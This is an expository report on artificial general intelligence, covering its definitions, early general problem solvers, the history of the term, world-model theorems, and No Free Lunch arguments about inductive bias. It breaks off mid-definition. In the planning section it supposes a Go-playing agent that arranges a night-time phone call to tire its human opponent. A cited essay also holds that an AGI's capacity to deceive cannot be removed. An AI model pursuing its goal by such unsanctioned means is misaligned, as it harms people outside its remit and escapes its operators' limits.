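# Artificial General Intelligence as the Study of Domain-General Problem Solving

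## What is artificial general intelligence, and how does studying it differ from narrow machine learning?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that can learn and solve problems across a very wide range of domains, including ones its designers did not build it for. The term also refers to research on how such a system could work. This research includes engineering as well as theoretical work that tries to define exactly what a general learner would be and what limits it would have.

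Writers usually explain AGI by contrast with narrow systems, which work only on the task or domain their designers intended. IEEE's overview *Artificial general intelligence* gives translation, protein structure prediction and game play as examples. A narrow system may do one of these very well and still be unable to apply what it has learned to anything else.

### Basic terms

Suppose a company builds a robot to clean flats. In the theory, the robot's control program is the agent, and the environment is everything the program has to deal with, including the rooms, the furniture, the dirt and usually the robot's own wheels and brushes. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, such as driving forward or lowering the brush. The environment then returns an observation (here a camera image and a reading from a bump sensor) and a reward, which is a number that scores how things are going.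 The company might set the reward at 1 for every gram of dirt that reaches the bin. The agent is judged on its total reward over time, so crossing a clean hallway can be worthwhile even though it earns nothing, because there may be a dirty kitchen on the other side.

The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. It is a function, usually written π, that takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards and gives the next action. A crude policy turns in a random direction at every wall, while a better one uses the history to work out which rooms are already clean.

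Outside the theory, people use "agent" loosely. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. OpenAI stresses that an agent completes tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own steps and tool use. The formal definition requires much less than either, so even a thermostat qualifies, though only just.

Engineers today would usually let a learning algorithm adjust the robot's policy rather than write it by hand. They might train it in, say, 1,000 single-storey flats with hard floors. The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which different layouts, floors and kinds of dirt turn up in training. Generalisation is good performance on cases that were not among the training examples. If the robot cleans another single-storey flat with hard floors, it has generalised within its training distribution,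 which a large enough sample gives good reason to expect. Generalising beyond that distribution, for example by coping with thick carpet or a staircase, would be more remarkable, because training in the 1,000 flats doesn't guarantee it.

A function is computable if some program, given any input to the function, stops after finitely many steps, however many, and outputs the right value. The robot's policy has to be computable because a computer runs it. If the engineers can write a simulator of a flat, then the flat is a computable environment at the simulator's level of detail. Some well-defined functions are not computable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine correctly, for every program and every input, whether that program will ever stop on that input. AGI theorists often take "all computable environments" as the widest class of worlds a general agent might face, but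 the ideal agents they define for that class are themselves not computable.

### Two research questions

Narrow machine learning is the study of how to do well on a task when the data and the score are already given. Suppose engineers want a policy for cleaning flats and have data from 1,000 of them. Let D be the distribution of flats, μ a single flat, and V(π, μ) the total reward that policy π can expect to collect there. The engineers look for the π with the highest average V(π, μ) over the flats that D produces. They have only π left to choose, because someone has already decided that the task is cleaning, that dirt in the bin is the measure of success, and that future flats will resemble the 1,000. Progress is easy to see under these conditions because it raises the score.

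AGI researchers remove D and study what would let one system do well on tasks nobody listed in advance. The robot might have to find a lost key, then keep the household accounts, then operate an appliance invented after the robot was built. Without a list of tasks, researchers cannot simply collect examples of each. They face more basic questions about what a learner must already have to pick up a skill at all, and which explanation it should prefer when several fit the little data it has. Even the meaning of "doing well" is not obvious, because averaging performance requires a range of environments and a way to weight them.

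In *Essentials of general intelligence*, the AI developer Peter Voss (2002) held that a generally intelligent system is distinguished by its ability to acquire and improve knowledge and skills, rather than by how many it has. Contrasting such systems with the AI of his day, he argued that when people select and format the data before a program receives it, some of the intelligence is in the people and not in the software. The 1,000 flats are an example, because the engineers worked out beforehand what the robot would need to see.

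Voss also conceded that designing a system for many tasks can make it worse at any one of them. If the designers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had also needed it to learn language, direct air traffic and make medical diagnoses, it would not have become champion, all other things being equal. This trade-off is a large part of why most research is narrow, since anyone who knows the task in advance would be foolish not to use that knowledge.

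### From general problem solving to specialists

The founders of artificial intelligence had general aims. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) planned a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that could use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They expected to make a significant advance on at least one of these goals in a single summer.

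The best-known early attempt at a general method was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell and Simon developed with the programmer Cliff Shaw and presented in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). GPS kept its method separate from the description of any particular problem. In this method, called means-ends analysis, the program compares the present state with the goal, picks out the most important difference, and selects an operator (a permitted move) that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator cannot yet be applied, meeting its conditions becomes the new goal, and the program repeats the process.

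A standard puzzle of the period illustrates the method. A monkey stands by the door of a room. Bananas hang out of reach from the middle of the ceiling, and a box sits by the window. The monkey can walk, push the box, climb onto it, and grab the bananas. Whoever sets the problem also supplies a table that links differences to operators (pushing changes where the box is, climbing changes the monkey's height) and ranks the differences by difficulty.

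1. The goal is for the monkey to hold the bananas. Grabbing would achieve this, but it requires the box to be under the bananas and the monkey to be on the box.
2. Those conditions become the new goal. The box is in the wrong place and the monkey is on the floor. The box ranks as the harder difference, so it comes first. Pushing would deal with it, but the monkey has to be at the box.
3. Being at the box becomes the new goal. Walking achieves it and requires nothing further, so the monkey walks to the window.
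4. The program returns to the goals it had put aside: the monkey pushes the box to the middle, climbs, and grabs.

The ranking matters because, if the monkey's height came first, the monkey would climb the box by the window and then have to get down again. The procedure itself is not specific to monkeys, and the same loop can work on a proof in logic with a different table.

GPS did not scale, for two reasons. The first was that harder problems required too much search. In the monkey's room, each difference has one sensible remedy, but in a harder problem several operators may reduce the same difference, and the program has to try them. Ten options at each of twenty steps make 10^20 sequences. McCarthy and colleagues had already remarked that trying all possible answers in order can solve any well-defined problem, but inefficiently. The second reason was that a person had to represent the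 problem for the program, which could be most of the work in a new domain. This meant deciding that the position of the box matters and the colour of the walls does not, writing down the operators, and ranking the differences. *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) discusses this difficulty.

DENDRAL, a Stanford chemistry program, showed how much specialised knowledge could speed up problem solving. It inferred a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, the record of fragments that appears when an electron beam breaks the molecule up. Its most general method generated every chemically plausible structure for a given formula and tested each one against a theory of fragmentation. One family of nitrogen compounds has 8 such structures with four carbon atoms and 1,238 with ten. In *On Generality and Problem Solving*, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg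 (1971) reported that the generator produced too many candidates and that testing them took too much computation. Applying the general theory earlier, to half-built structures, also took too much computation, but knowledge of particular chemical families helped. They estimated that, on the amines, the specialised methods ran up to 30,000 times faster than the most general ones. Feigenbaum's archive note on the paper identifies it as the first publication of the "knowledge is power" generalisation.

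By the mid-1970s this approach had produced the field of expert systems, programs that contain large amounts of knowledge about one domain. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983), who helped build GPS, doubted that the turn to expert systems was a change of paradigm, because they still relied on search unless their problems were very easy relative to the knowledge they contained. He also noted that from roughly 1965 to 1975 interest had moved the other way, towards common-sense reasoning on toy problems like the monkey's. Still, applied work on given tasks came to dominate, and it remained dominant when researchers replaced hand-written rules with statistical learning.

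### The name

The physicist Mark Gubrud made the first known use of "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper in which he feared an arms race between states whose factories and armies could run without people. He used the term for systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can gain general knowledge and reason with it, and can do the work of a human mind almost anywhere in industry or war.

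Few AI researchers noticed, and the term was later coined again. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. According to Goertzel (2011) in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He preferred the new name to "strong AI" partly because the opposite term, "weak AI", seemed needlessly dismissive of programs like Deep Blue, and partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Voss's essay was written as a chapter for the same book.

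The term "artificial general intelligence" was also a criticism of the AI field. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as a reaction by researchers who thought that projects like Deep Blue had narrowed the field and lost sight of its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative used to separate those doing meaningful work from everyone else. She has a point, since much of the supposedly frivolous work, including game playing, later helped advance machine intelligence generally.

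### Language models and the old contrast

Voss expected narrow research to converge with AGI eventually, though by a long and inefficient route. His own plan began with roughly animal-level abilities and left language for later, but much of the convergence has now come from work on language.

A large language model is a neural network whose basic training is to predict the next word in a text. This is a narrow research problem in form, because the data are available and the score is how much probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Yet one training run yields competence in translation, programming, law, mathematics and much else, without anyone setting up each as a separate task. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google's explanation that next-word prediction is special because doing it well demands considerable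 knowledge of the world as well as grammar. For instance, being able to add helps a model predict the last line of a worked sum. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it leads to a broader capacity. He does not claim this for humans, who can lose language through brain damage and still play chess.

Language models trained to predict the next word have acquired many other skills, so training on a single task no longer shows that a system is narrow. The source of this breadth is harder to establish. When the training text includes much of the internet, it is difficult to say what lies outside the training distribution, and success on a strange-looking problem may be generalisation beyond the data or within an enormous body of it. IEEE records the recurring argument that current systems owe their breadth to sheer exposure, and also notes that passing a benchmark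 does not show how a system reached its answer. Explaining why next-word prediction leads to so many other skills, and where that would stop, requires studying learning in general rather than only improving scores on the prediction task.

### How the meaning drifted

As AI systems grew broader, definitions of "AGI" shifted from breadth to the work a system can do and its economic effects. *AGI*, a briefing from the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists several definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Other definitions are based only on economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% annual growth in world output. METR itself uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. The restriction to non-physical work is part of the same shift. Mitchell told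 Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

In one respect, the term "AGI" has returned to its original meaning, since Gubrud's 1997 definition already combined human-level ability with the replacement of human labour. Researchers in the 2000s emphasised learning. They too expected machines to surpass the human level eventually, but Goertzel regards that level as an arbitrary point on the scale of ability.

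Generality and level of performance are separate dimensions. Musser's examples are pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. An economic threshold for AGI combines the two dimensions and also depends on prices, regulation and how quickly firms adopt new tools. Much of the disagreement over the September 2026 claims that AGI has arrived is about which of these things should define AGI.

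This report uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as researchers do, to mean a system that can learn and solve problems across a very wide range of domains, including ones its designers did not build it for. The definition does not require human-level performance or any other particular level. Generality is also a matter of degree, and Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, because each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

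## Is there one ability behind competence in many domains?

A system that learns in many domains might use one general ability or a large collection of separate ones. If it relies mostly on one ability, engineers who train it to design medicines may also make it better at designing poisons, whether or not they want to. If the abilities are separate, engineers have to build or train each one.

### Humans and chimpanzees

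The main evidence for a single ability comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two species share most of their DNA, and a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yet humans do calculus, design aircraft and run insurance companies, and chimpanzees do none of these. Natural selection cannot have prepared humans for each activity separately, because skill at calculus did not help our ancestors survive. Bees build hives and beavers build dams because each species evolved an instinct for one kind of structure. A human engineer has neither instinct but can learn to build both structures, and can put a honeycomb inside a dam if that makes the dam stronger.

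Humans outdo chimpanzees in thousands of domains, which probably has a common cause, though luck might explain an advantage in just one. The usual proposal is that even domains that look very different share many subproblems, and that evolution made humans better at those subproblems. For example, a sailor steering a boat and a smith hammering hot iron both predict what a movement will do, watch the result, correct the next movement, and break a long job into stages. Selection for better toolmaking could have improved all of these skills and, as a by-product, made humans capable of calculus.

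The argument leaves open how many shared subproblems there are. The human brain may have one new mechanism, or a dozen modest improvements and more neurons. Culture also explains part of human competence, since each generation inherits language and accumulated knowledge. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay that defends a strong version of the single-ability view, concedes that humans hunted and gathered for thousands of years after their brains had reached modern size. But chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn algebra, so something about the human brain makes it possible to absorb human culture in every domain it covers.

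This ability is easy to confuse with Spearman's g, which describes differences between humans. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others (marks in French and English had a correlation of 0.67), and he attributed the pattern to a general factor, g. Factor analysis, the method behind g, only picks up things that vary within the sample, and every pupil in Spearman's sample had whatever separates humans from chimpanzees. Similarly, measuring the speed of a thousand pigeons could help explain why some are faster, but not how pigeons stay in the air. The argument from chimpanzees would therefore be unaffected if g turned out to be a statistical artefact.

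### Planning across domains

A somewhat more specific view is that general intelligence consists of learning to model many domains and making plans that work within and across them. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was superhuman at searching for moves that would lead to a won position. But it could not plan across domains, because its plans contained only legal Go moves.

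The final position in an actual match depends on much more than the moves. Lee's moves depend on how alert he is, which depends on how he slept and so on whether his phone rang at three in the morning. A general agent whose goal was to win could learn all this and arrange the phone call. Finding that plan would require knowing that the opponent is human, that tired humans play worse, that noise wakes people and that phones make noise. The agent would need all of these facts together, because if it knew about phones but not about sleep, it would have no reason to arrange the call.

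The number of plans available to an agent grows quickly as it learns new domains, because each domain can supply a step in plans that also use the others. Some part of the system has to combine these steps, so a set of narrow experts may not make a general planner, even if together they know everything relevant.

### How near is one ability to another?

Much of the practical disagreement about general intelligence is over how much more design or training a system that can do X would need before it could do Y.

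For some pairs of tasks, a system that can do one needs almost no additional ability to do the other. A system that can drive blue cars can also drive red ones, and engineers who wanted to prevent this would have to add a special mechanism, which might fail. Driving skill doesn't depend on the car's color, so teaching an AI to drive only blue cars would not make it safe. At the opposite extreme, a program can play perfect noughts and crosses with a small table of positions, but improving the table would not bring it closer to writing a novel. People have often overestimated how much ability a task requires. For example, some serious observers wrongly expected that superhuman Go would need something close to general intelligence.

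The disputed cases lie between these extremes. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* puts nearly everything important at the blue-and-red-car end. According to the essay, engineers could not remove an AGI's ability to deceive without also removing its ability to invent nanotechnology, because both use the same capacity to model a system and find a way to reach a goal. The essay also treats general intelligence as all or nothing, comparing it to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any computation given enough time and memory, which a set of rules either has or lacks.

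The analogy shows that a capability can have a sharp threshold, but not that this one does. Some very simple systems are Turing-complete, so Turing-completeness cannot be what separates humans from chimpanzees, let alone good engineers from bad ones. The essay allows for large differences in speed, memory and skill among systems above the threshold, which make it hard to tell from outside whether the ability is all or nothing or a matter of degree.

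### A theorem about world models

One subproblem that different tasks may share is predicting what actions will lead to. An internal representation that supports such predictions is called a world model, though *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers everything from video generators to learned simulators. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues defined the term precisely and proved that agents of a certain kind must have a world model.

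In this setting, the environment has finitely many states. The probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action, and these probabilities never change. The agent can reach any state from any other and has at least two actions. It sees the whole state, and its policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action. A world model is an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

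Goals consist of subgoals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen" or "be at the charger in the next step". A goal can require several subgoals in order and can allow alternatives ("do this sequence or that one"). Its depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

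The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, the cleaning robot might sometimes get over the kitchen doorsill when it drives forward and sometimes slip back, and an engineer might want to know the probability p that it gets over. The engineer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can switch its light on and then get over the sill at most r times in ten tries, or it can leave the light off and get over more than r times in ten tries. The robot can't influence how often it slips, so it can only choose the likelier alternative, and its first action shows which one it chose.

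Suppose p is 0.7. If r is 6, "more than 6" has a probability of about 0.65, so a perfect robot leaves the light off. If r is 7, "at most 7" has a probability of about 0.62, so it turns the light on. An engineer who raises r one step at a time and sees the switch at 7 can work out that p lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 tries, the range would be about 0.01 wide. By repeating this for every state, action and next state, the engineer can build a model of the whole flat without watching the robot move around in it. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact.

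Richens and colleagues proved that the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true transition probability. If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the depth is 50, the bound is about 0.11. Getting it down to 0.01 takes a depth of roughly 5,600. For rare events the bound is weak in relative terms. If P is 0.001, the bound at depth 50 is nearly seven times P, so the agent may know nothing about the event. They also proved that an agent that only pursues goals for the very next step needs no such model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely.

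They tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents violated the theorem's main assumption, because at every depth they failed completely at some goals. The extracted models were still fairly accurate, and their average error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny.

The result bears on the single-ability question because an accurate world model helps with any goal in the environment it models. An agent with thousands of goals in the flat has the same prediction problem in all of them. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain how training on a limited set of tasks leads to success on others. They infer that general agents cannot be "model-free", meaning that they cannot learn good responses without learning how the world works.

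However, "general" here means able to reach many goals in one environment. A robot could meet the theorem's conditions in one small maze and fail everywhere else, which would make it a narrow system. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent with models of two environments built both with the same ability. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a fixed one, because it can require knowing which features of the environment cause which.

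The theorem also leaves open whether the agent uses its world model to plan. It establishes that the policy contains the information, in the sense that someone can recover it with the right queries. This could be true of a robot that has a huge table of learned responses.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that cannot see the whole state. It also shows that much simpler goals, with only two alternative sequences, are enough. The extension makes the theorem's assumptions look stranger, because the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. This is possible because the goals refer to the hidden states and set no time limit. The agent needs the transition probability and some arithmetic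 to choose its bet. It can then act at random until the required events have happened, without ever knowing that it has succeeded. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

The competence assumption is also very demanding. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that for any δ below 1, there is some depth at which an imperfect agent does worse than the guarantee on at least one goal. Their proof covers agents that act only on the present state and the goal, so it matters less for agents with a memory, which could keep track of the subgoals they have completed. Their alternative, which seems realistic, is to test an agent one transition at a time. Where the agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, they can bound the error of its model there. The tester must already know the transition's true probability, because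 the test compares the agent's model with it. An agent that books flights online may know exactly what the login button does and have no idea about the rest of the site. If real agents are like this, an agent that is competent in many tasks knows some parts of its environment well and others poorly, and the parts that matter are the ones its plans depend on.

### The objection that humans are specialists

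The argument from chimpanzees assumes that human intelligence is general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, deny this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that humans are good at the tasks that mattered for their survival, and think their intelligence is general because they cannot see the tasks outside this range. Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player in history, but an ordinary computer program beats him easily, so he is good at chess only by human standards.

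Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind objected in December 2025 to the claim that humans are not general. They said that people who make this claim confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that within real limits humans can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

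I think both sides are right, because they are answering different questions. Humans do fail at most possible problems. For example, no human can recover a long random string from its cryptographic hash, a scrambled fingerprint of the string, and if the hash is secure, neither could any other mind that fits in the universe. But the argument from chimpanzees depends only on humans learning far more domains than chimpanzees do, including many that evolution did not prepare them for. Carlsen's losses to computers don't change that. Goldfeder and colleagues remark that writing a program to beat him is not particularly difficult, but humans write such programs, and programming is another skill that was not important on the savannah.

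Their other argument is that a system that devotes all its capacity to one task should beat a system that divides it among many, much as Voss said of Deep Blue, and that the No Free Lunch theorems rule out a method that is best on every problem. They do not expect one AI to be the best at both folding proteins and folding laundry, but they make an exception for a system that develops specialised parts internally. With that exception, the argument is about how a broad system should be organised, and it allows a single system to do both jobs.

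As a replacement for AGI they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure progress by how fast it learns new tasks. This is closer to the original idea of AGI than their title suggests, since researchers such as Voss also put learning ahead of accumulated skill. It also means nobody needs to list every skill in advance. But they leave "useful" undefined, and the proposal doesn't remove the question of a common ability, because a system that quickly learns many unrelated kinds of task could rely on one learning mechanism or several. Many tasks could share the two things they suggest, general knowledge from unlabelled data and world models for planning.

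### Many services and no general agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that AI could become able to do practically everything but denies that this requires a general agent. He pictures a growing collection of services, such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design, each doing a limited job for a client. One of these services develops new ones, building a system for each new task that comes up. Drexler calls this arrangement comprehensive AI services.

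His argument starts from an ambiguity in the word "intelligent", which can describe a child who learns fast or an expert who performs well. In humans the two abilities go together, since a person learns by doing and keeps what she learns. In software, one part of a system can learn while another part acts. A company can collect data from a million cars, train a new driving program in one place and send it to all the cars, which then drive without learning anything. Neither part has to be a single agent with long-term goals of its own.

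Drexler therefore does not really reject the idea of a common ability. He defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he places it in the development process rather than in an agent. This matters for safety because a process that builds a translation program on request has no obvious reason to interfere in people's lives.

One reply, suggested by the Go example, is that some valuable plans run through many domains, and a collection of services can find them only if something coordinates the services. Drexler agrees that high-level services will coordinate lower-level ones. But a coordinator that can combine medicine, law and logistics in a plan for any client looks much like a general planner, even if it shuts down when the job is done. How often this matters depends on how many tasks cross domains. Few tasks require both organic chemistry and ancient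 Greek, but running a company draws on many domains at once.

Another reply is that people may build general agents even if services would be enough, because a single agent is more convenient or because someone wants an advantage over rivals. Drexler can accept this too. He describes such agents as possible, and possibly dangerous, products of AI development, but he claims that the development does not depend on them.

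### What the breadth of current models settles

A single language model now covers many domains, so engineers do not have to build a separate system for each one to get broad competence. This fits poorly with part of Drexler's picture, since he expected services as different as translation and theorem proving to come from largely separate systems. His broader point holds up better, because the same model can do a bounded job for a client and then stop.

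It is still unclear whether one ability produces this breadth. A large network has room for many separate skills, and Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some models send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. The argument from chimpanzees is also hard to apply to language models. It worked because our ancestors were never selected for their skill at calculus, whereas language models are trained on many calculus textbooks.

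Experiments on transfer would be more informative than a longer list of skills. Researchers could train one copy of a model further in programming, then compare it with an untouched copy on a different task, such as medical diagnosis. If the first copy improved at diagnosis without further medical training, that would be evidence that the two tasks share subproblems. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks have a common structure and can hurt when they compete for capacity. If so, the results of these experiments may vary with the pair of tasks chosen.

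Some people who believe in a single core ability think language models lack it. *Foom & Doom 1* argues for a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have yet to discover, and cites the human brain as proof that it can exist. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* explains how language models succeed without such a core. If you tell a model that a nonsense word equals −1 and ask for 3 plus that word, it answers 2. According to the essay, the model puts the new word into a procedure it learned in training, and all its apparent flexibility is of this kind, but at higher levels of abstraction.

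That account is hard to refute, because almost any success could come from a sufficiently abstract procedure. But the essay also predicts that systems without the core will contribute nothing useful to research, and models now do original mathematics. Either they have the core, or a system can do a good deal of research without it. A cleaner test would be to leave a whole field out of a model's training data and see how quickly the model learns it.

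## Can any learner do well on every problem?

A learner that generalises has to go beyond its data. After 1,000 flats, the cleaning robot must guess about the next one, and logic alone allows any guess. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some guesses over others that fit the same data. Engineers sometimes choose a bias explicitly, for example by allowing only straight-line relationships. A bias can also come from the design of a neural network or the order in which a program tries its hypotheses.

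The No Free Lunch theorems show that if every conceivable problem counts equally, every learner does only as well as random guessing on cases it has not seen. A general learner therefore needs a bias, and no single bias suits every problem.

### The counting argument

The computer scientist David Wolpert proved the best-known versions for learning in the 1990s. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that needs only counting. Suppose a function f assigns one of k possible outputs to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs. Then exactly k^(n−m) functions agree with the data. For any unseen input, each possible output comes from k^(n−m−1) of these functions.

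To prove this, we count the functions that fit the data. The data fix f on the m inputs the learner has seen and leave the other n − m free. Each free input can have any of the k outputs, so there are k^(n−m) ways to complete the function. If we fix the output of one unseen input, the remaining n − m − 1 are still free, which leaves k^(n−m−1) functions whichever output we choose.

In their example, there are 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered from 0 to 18. A learner sees f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11 and has to predict f(0). The other 16 inputs could each have any of the 19 outputs, so 19^16 functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion. Each possible value of f(0) occurs in 19^15 of them, about 15 quintillion. The learner has to make the same prediction for all of these functions because it has seen the same three examples, so it is right for one function in 19, whether it gives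 the obvious answer, 0, or always answers 7.

Wolpert's theorem, as stated in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), is that every learner averages 50% on unseen cases when there are only two outputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, stress that the theorem covers only algorithms that use only the data. Someone who knows that f is a straight line can do better, but that knowledge did not come from the three examples.

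A similar result holds for optimisation, where a program searches for the input with the highest output by choosing which input to try next. Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that, under certain conditions, all search methods do equally well on average over all functions. The reason is much the same. If every function counts equally, the outputs a program has already seen carry no information about the others, so moving towards higher outputs finds the highest one no faster, on average, than moving towards lower ones.

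Real problems are not a uniform sample of all functions. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, observe that a uniform weighting makes data worthless from the start. Under that weighting, after 1,000 years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one. But Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies that his theorems assume anything about the world. He uses the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms, and he also gives a version that averages over all the probability distributions that problems might come from. If algorithm A beats algorithm B under some of these distributions, B beats A by a corresponding amount under the rest.

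Anyone who recommends A therefore has to say which non-uniform distribution the world follows, not just that it is non-uniform, because a learner's performance depends on how well its bias matches that distribution. Wolpert gives an explicit formula for this match in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

### Why f(0) = 0 looks right

Almost everyone who sees the three examples guesses f₁(x) = x. Another function, f₂(x), is the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19. It fits the examples just as well, because the product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, but it gives f₂(0) = 9.

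Statistical learning theory supports choosing a small class of functions but does not determine which one, so it does not by itself favor f₁ over f₂. A learner that considers a great many functions will probably find one that fits three examples by luck. In this arithmetic there are 19^4 = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less but only 19^2 = 361 straight lines, so a good fit by a straight line is better evidence. But f₂ also belongs to a class of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and a learner that commits to this class before seeing any data has the same protection against lucky fits. A learner restricted to either class will do badly if the true function belongs to the other.

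Computer scientists often cite a theorem in support of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Roughly, if a learner finds a short hypothesis that fits enough data, the hypothesis will probably do well on new data from the same source. Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, argues that the theorem does not support the razor at all, because a very similar theorem would justify preferring complex hypotheses. The example above suggests why. The guarantee depends on how few hypotheses the learner considers, and a set of 361 odd cubics is as small as a set of 361 lines. But Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends a qualified justification of the razor from the same body of theory.

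Testing on held-out data does not supply a bias either. Suppose a statistician picks functions at random from those that fit the three examples and tests each one on two more inputs. About one in 361 passes. A function that passes fits all five examples, but its outputs on the other 14 inputs are still random. Held-out tests work well in practice because people test hypotheses they already had some reason to try.

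### Learning a bias from past problems

Perhaps a learner could get its bias from experience. Suppose it has faced 1,000 problems, each with 19 inputs and 19 outputs. After each problem, someone showed it the whole function, which was always f(x) = x. It now faces problem 1,001.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that this record doesn't help without some further bias. Each of the 19^19 possible functions can be given a number. The list of problems is then itself a function from each position in the list to the number of the function there, and the learner has seen its first 1,000 values. By the same counting argument as before, each of the 19^19 functions comes next in equally many of the lists that match those values. No Free Lunch therefore also applies to learning how to learn.

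Evolution does not get around this. In a toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues, an infinite population of creatures is born with fixed functions from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. Each day brings one input, and only the creatures that give the right output survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor fits the three examples. But if the starting population contained all functions in equal numbers, only one in 19 of these survivors lives through the fourth day. Natural selection can therefore produce creatures that generalise only if the starting population was already uneven. Ebtekar and colleagues think it was, because randomly arranged molecules form simple circuits more often than complicated ones.

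Goldblum and colleagues argue, more practically, that real datasets share a great deal of simple structure and that neural networks are biased towards such structure. This may well explain why networks have worked so far. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute this, but they point out that the argument rests on past success, so anyone who expects the match between networks and data to continue is already relying on a bias. They also ask what the structure is simple relative to.

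David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that experience cannot justify predictions about the future, because any such justification assumes that the future will resemble the past. *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (Schurz, 2016) describes No Free Lunch as a more radical version of Hume's argument. Schurz's response is meta-induction, which scores all the available prediction methods on their record and gives more weight to those that have done best. Whatever the data, a learner that does this properly always has low regret, which is how far it falls behind the best method in its pool.

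Low regret is compatible with No Free Lunch because every method in the pool may be bad. Wolpert accepts that meta-induction is a real free lunch, which comes from correlations between the errors of different methods. He doubts that it justifies science, because scientists compare only a few theories at a time and seldom switch. He also thought that Schurz had to favour a particular prior (the probabilities a learner assigns before it sees data). Schurz flatly denies this in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023).

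### A bias towards short programs

In 1964, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff described a learner whose pool contains every program. The method, now called Solomonoff induction, gives more weight to simpler programs, and it measures simplicity by length. The related measure for data is Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal (Turing-complete) computer U:

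K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

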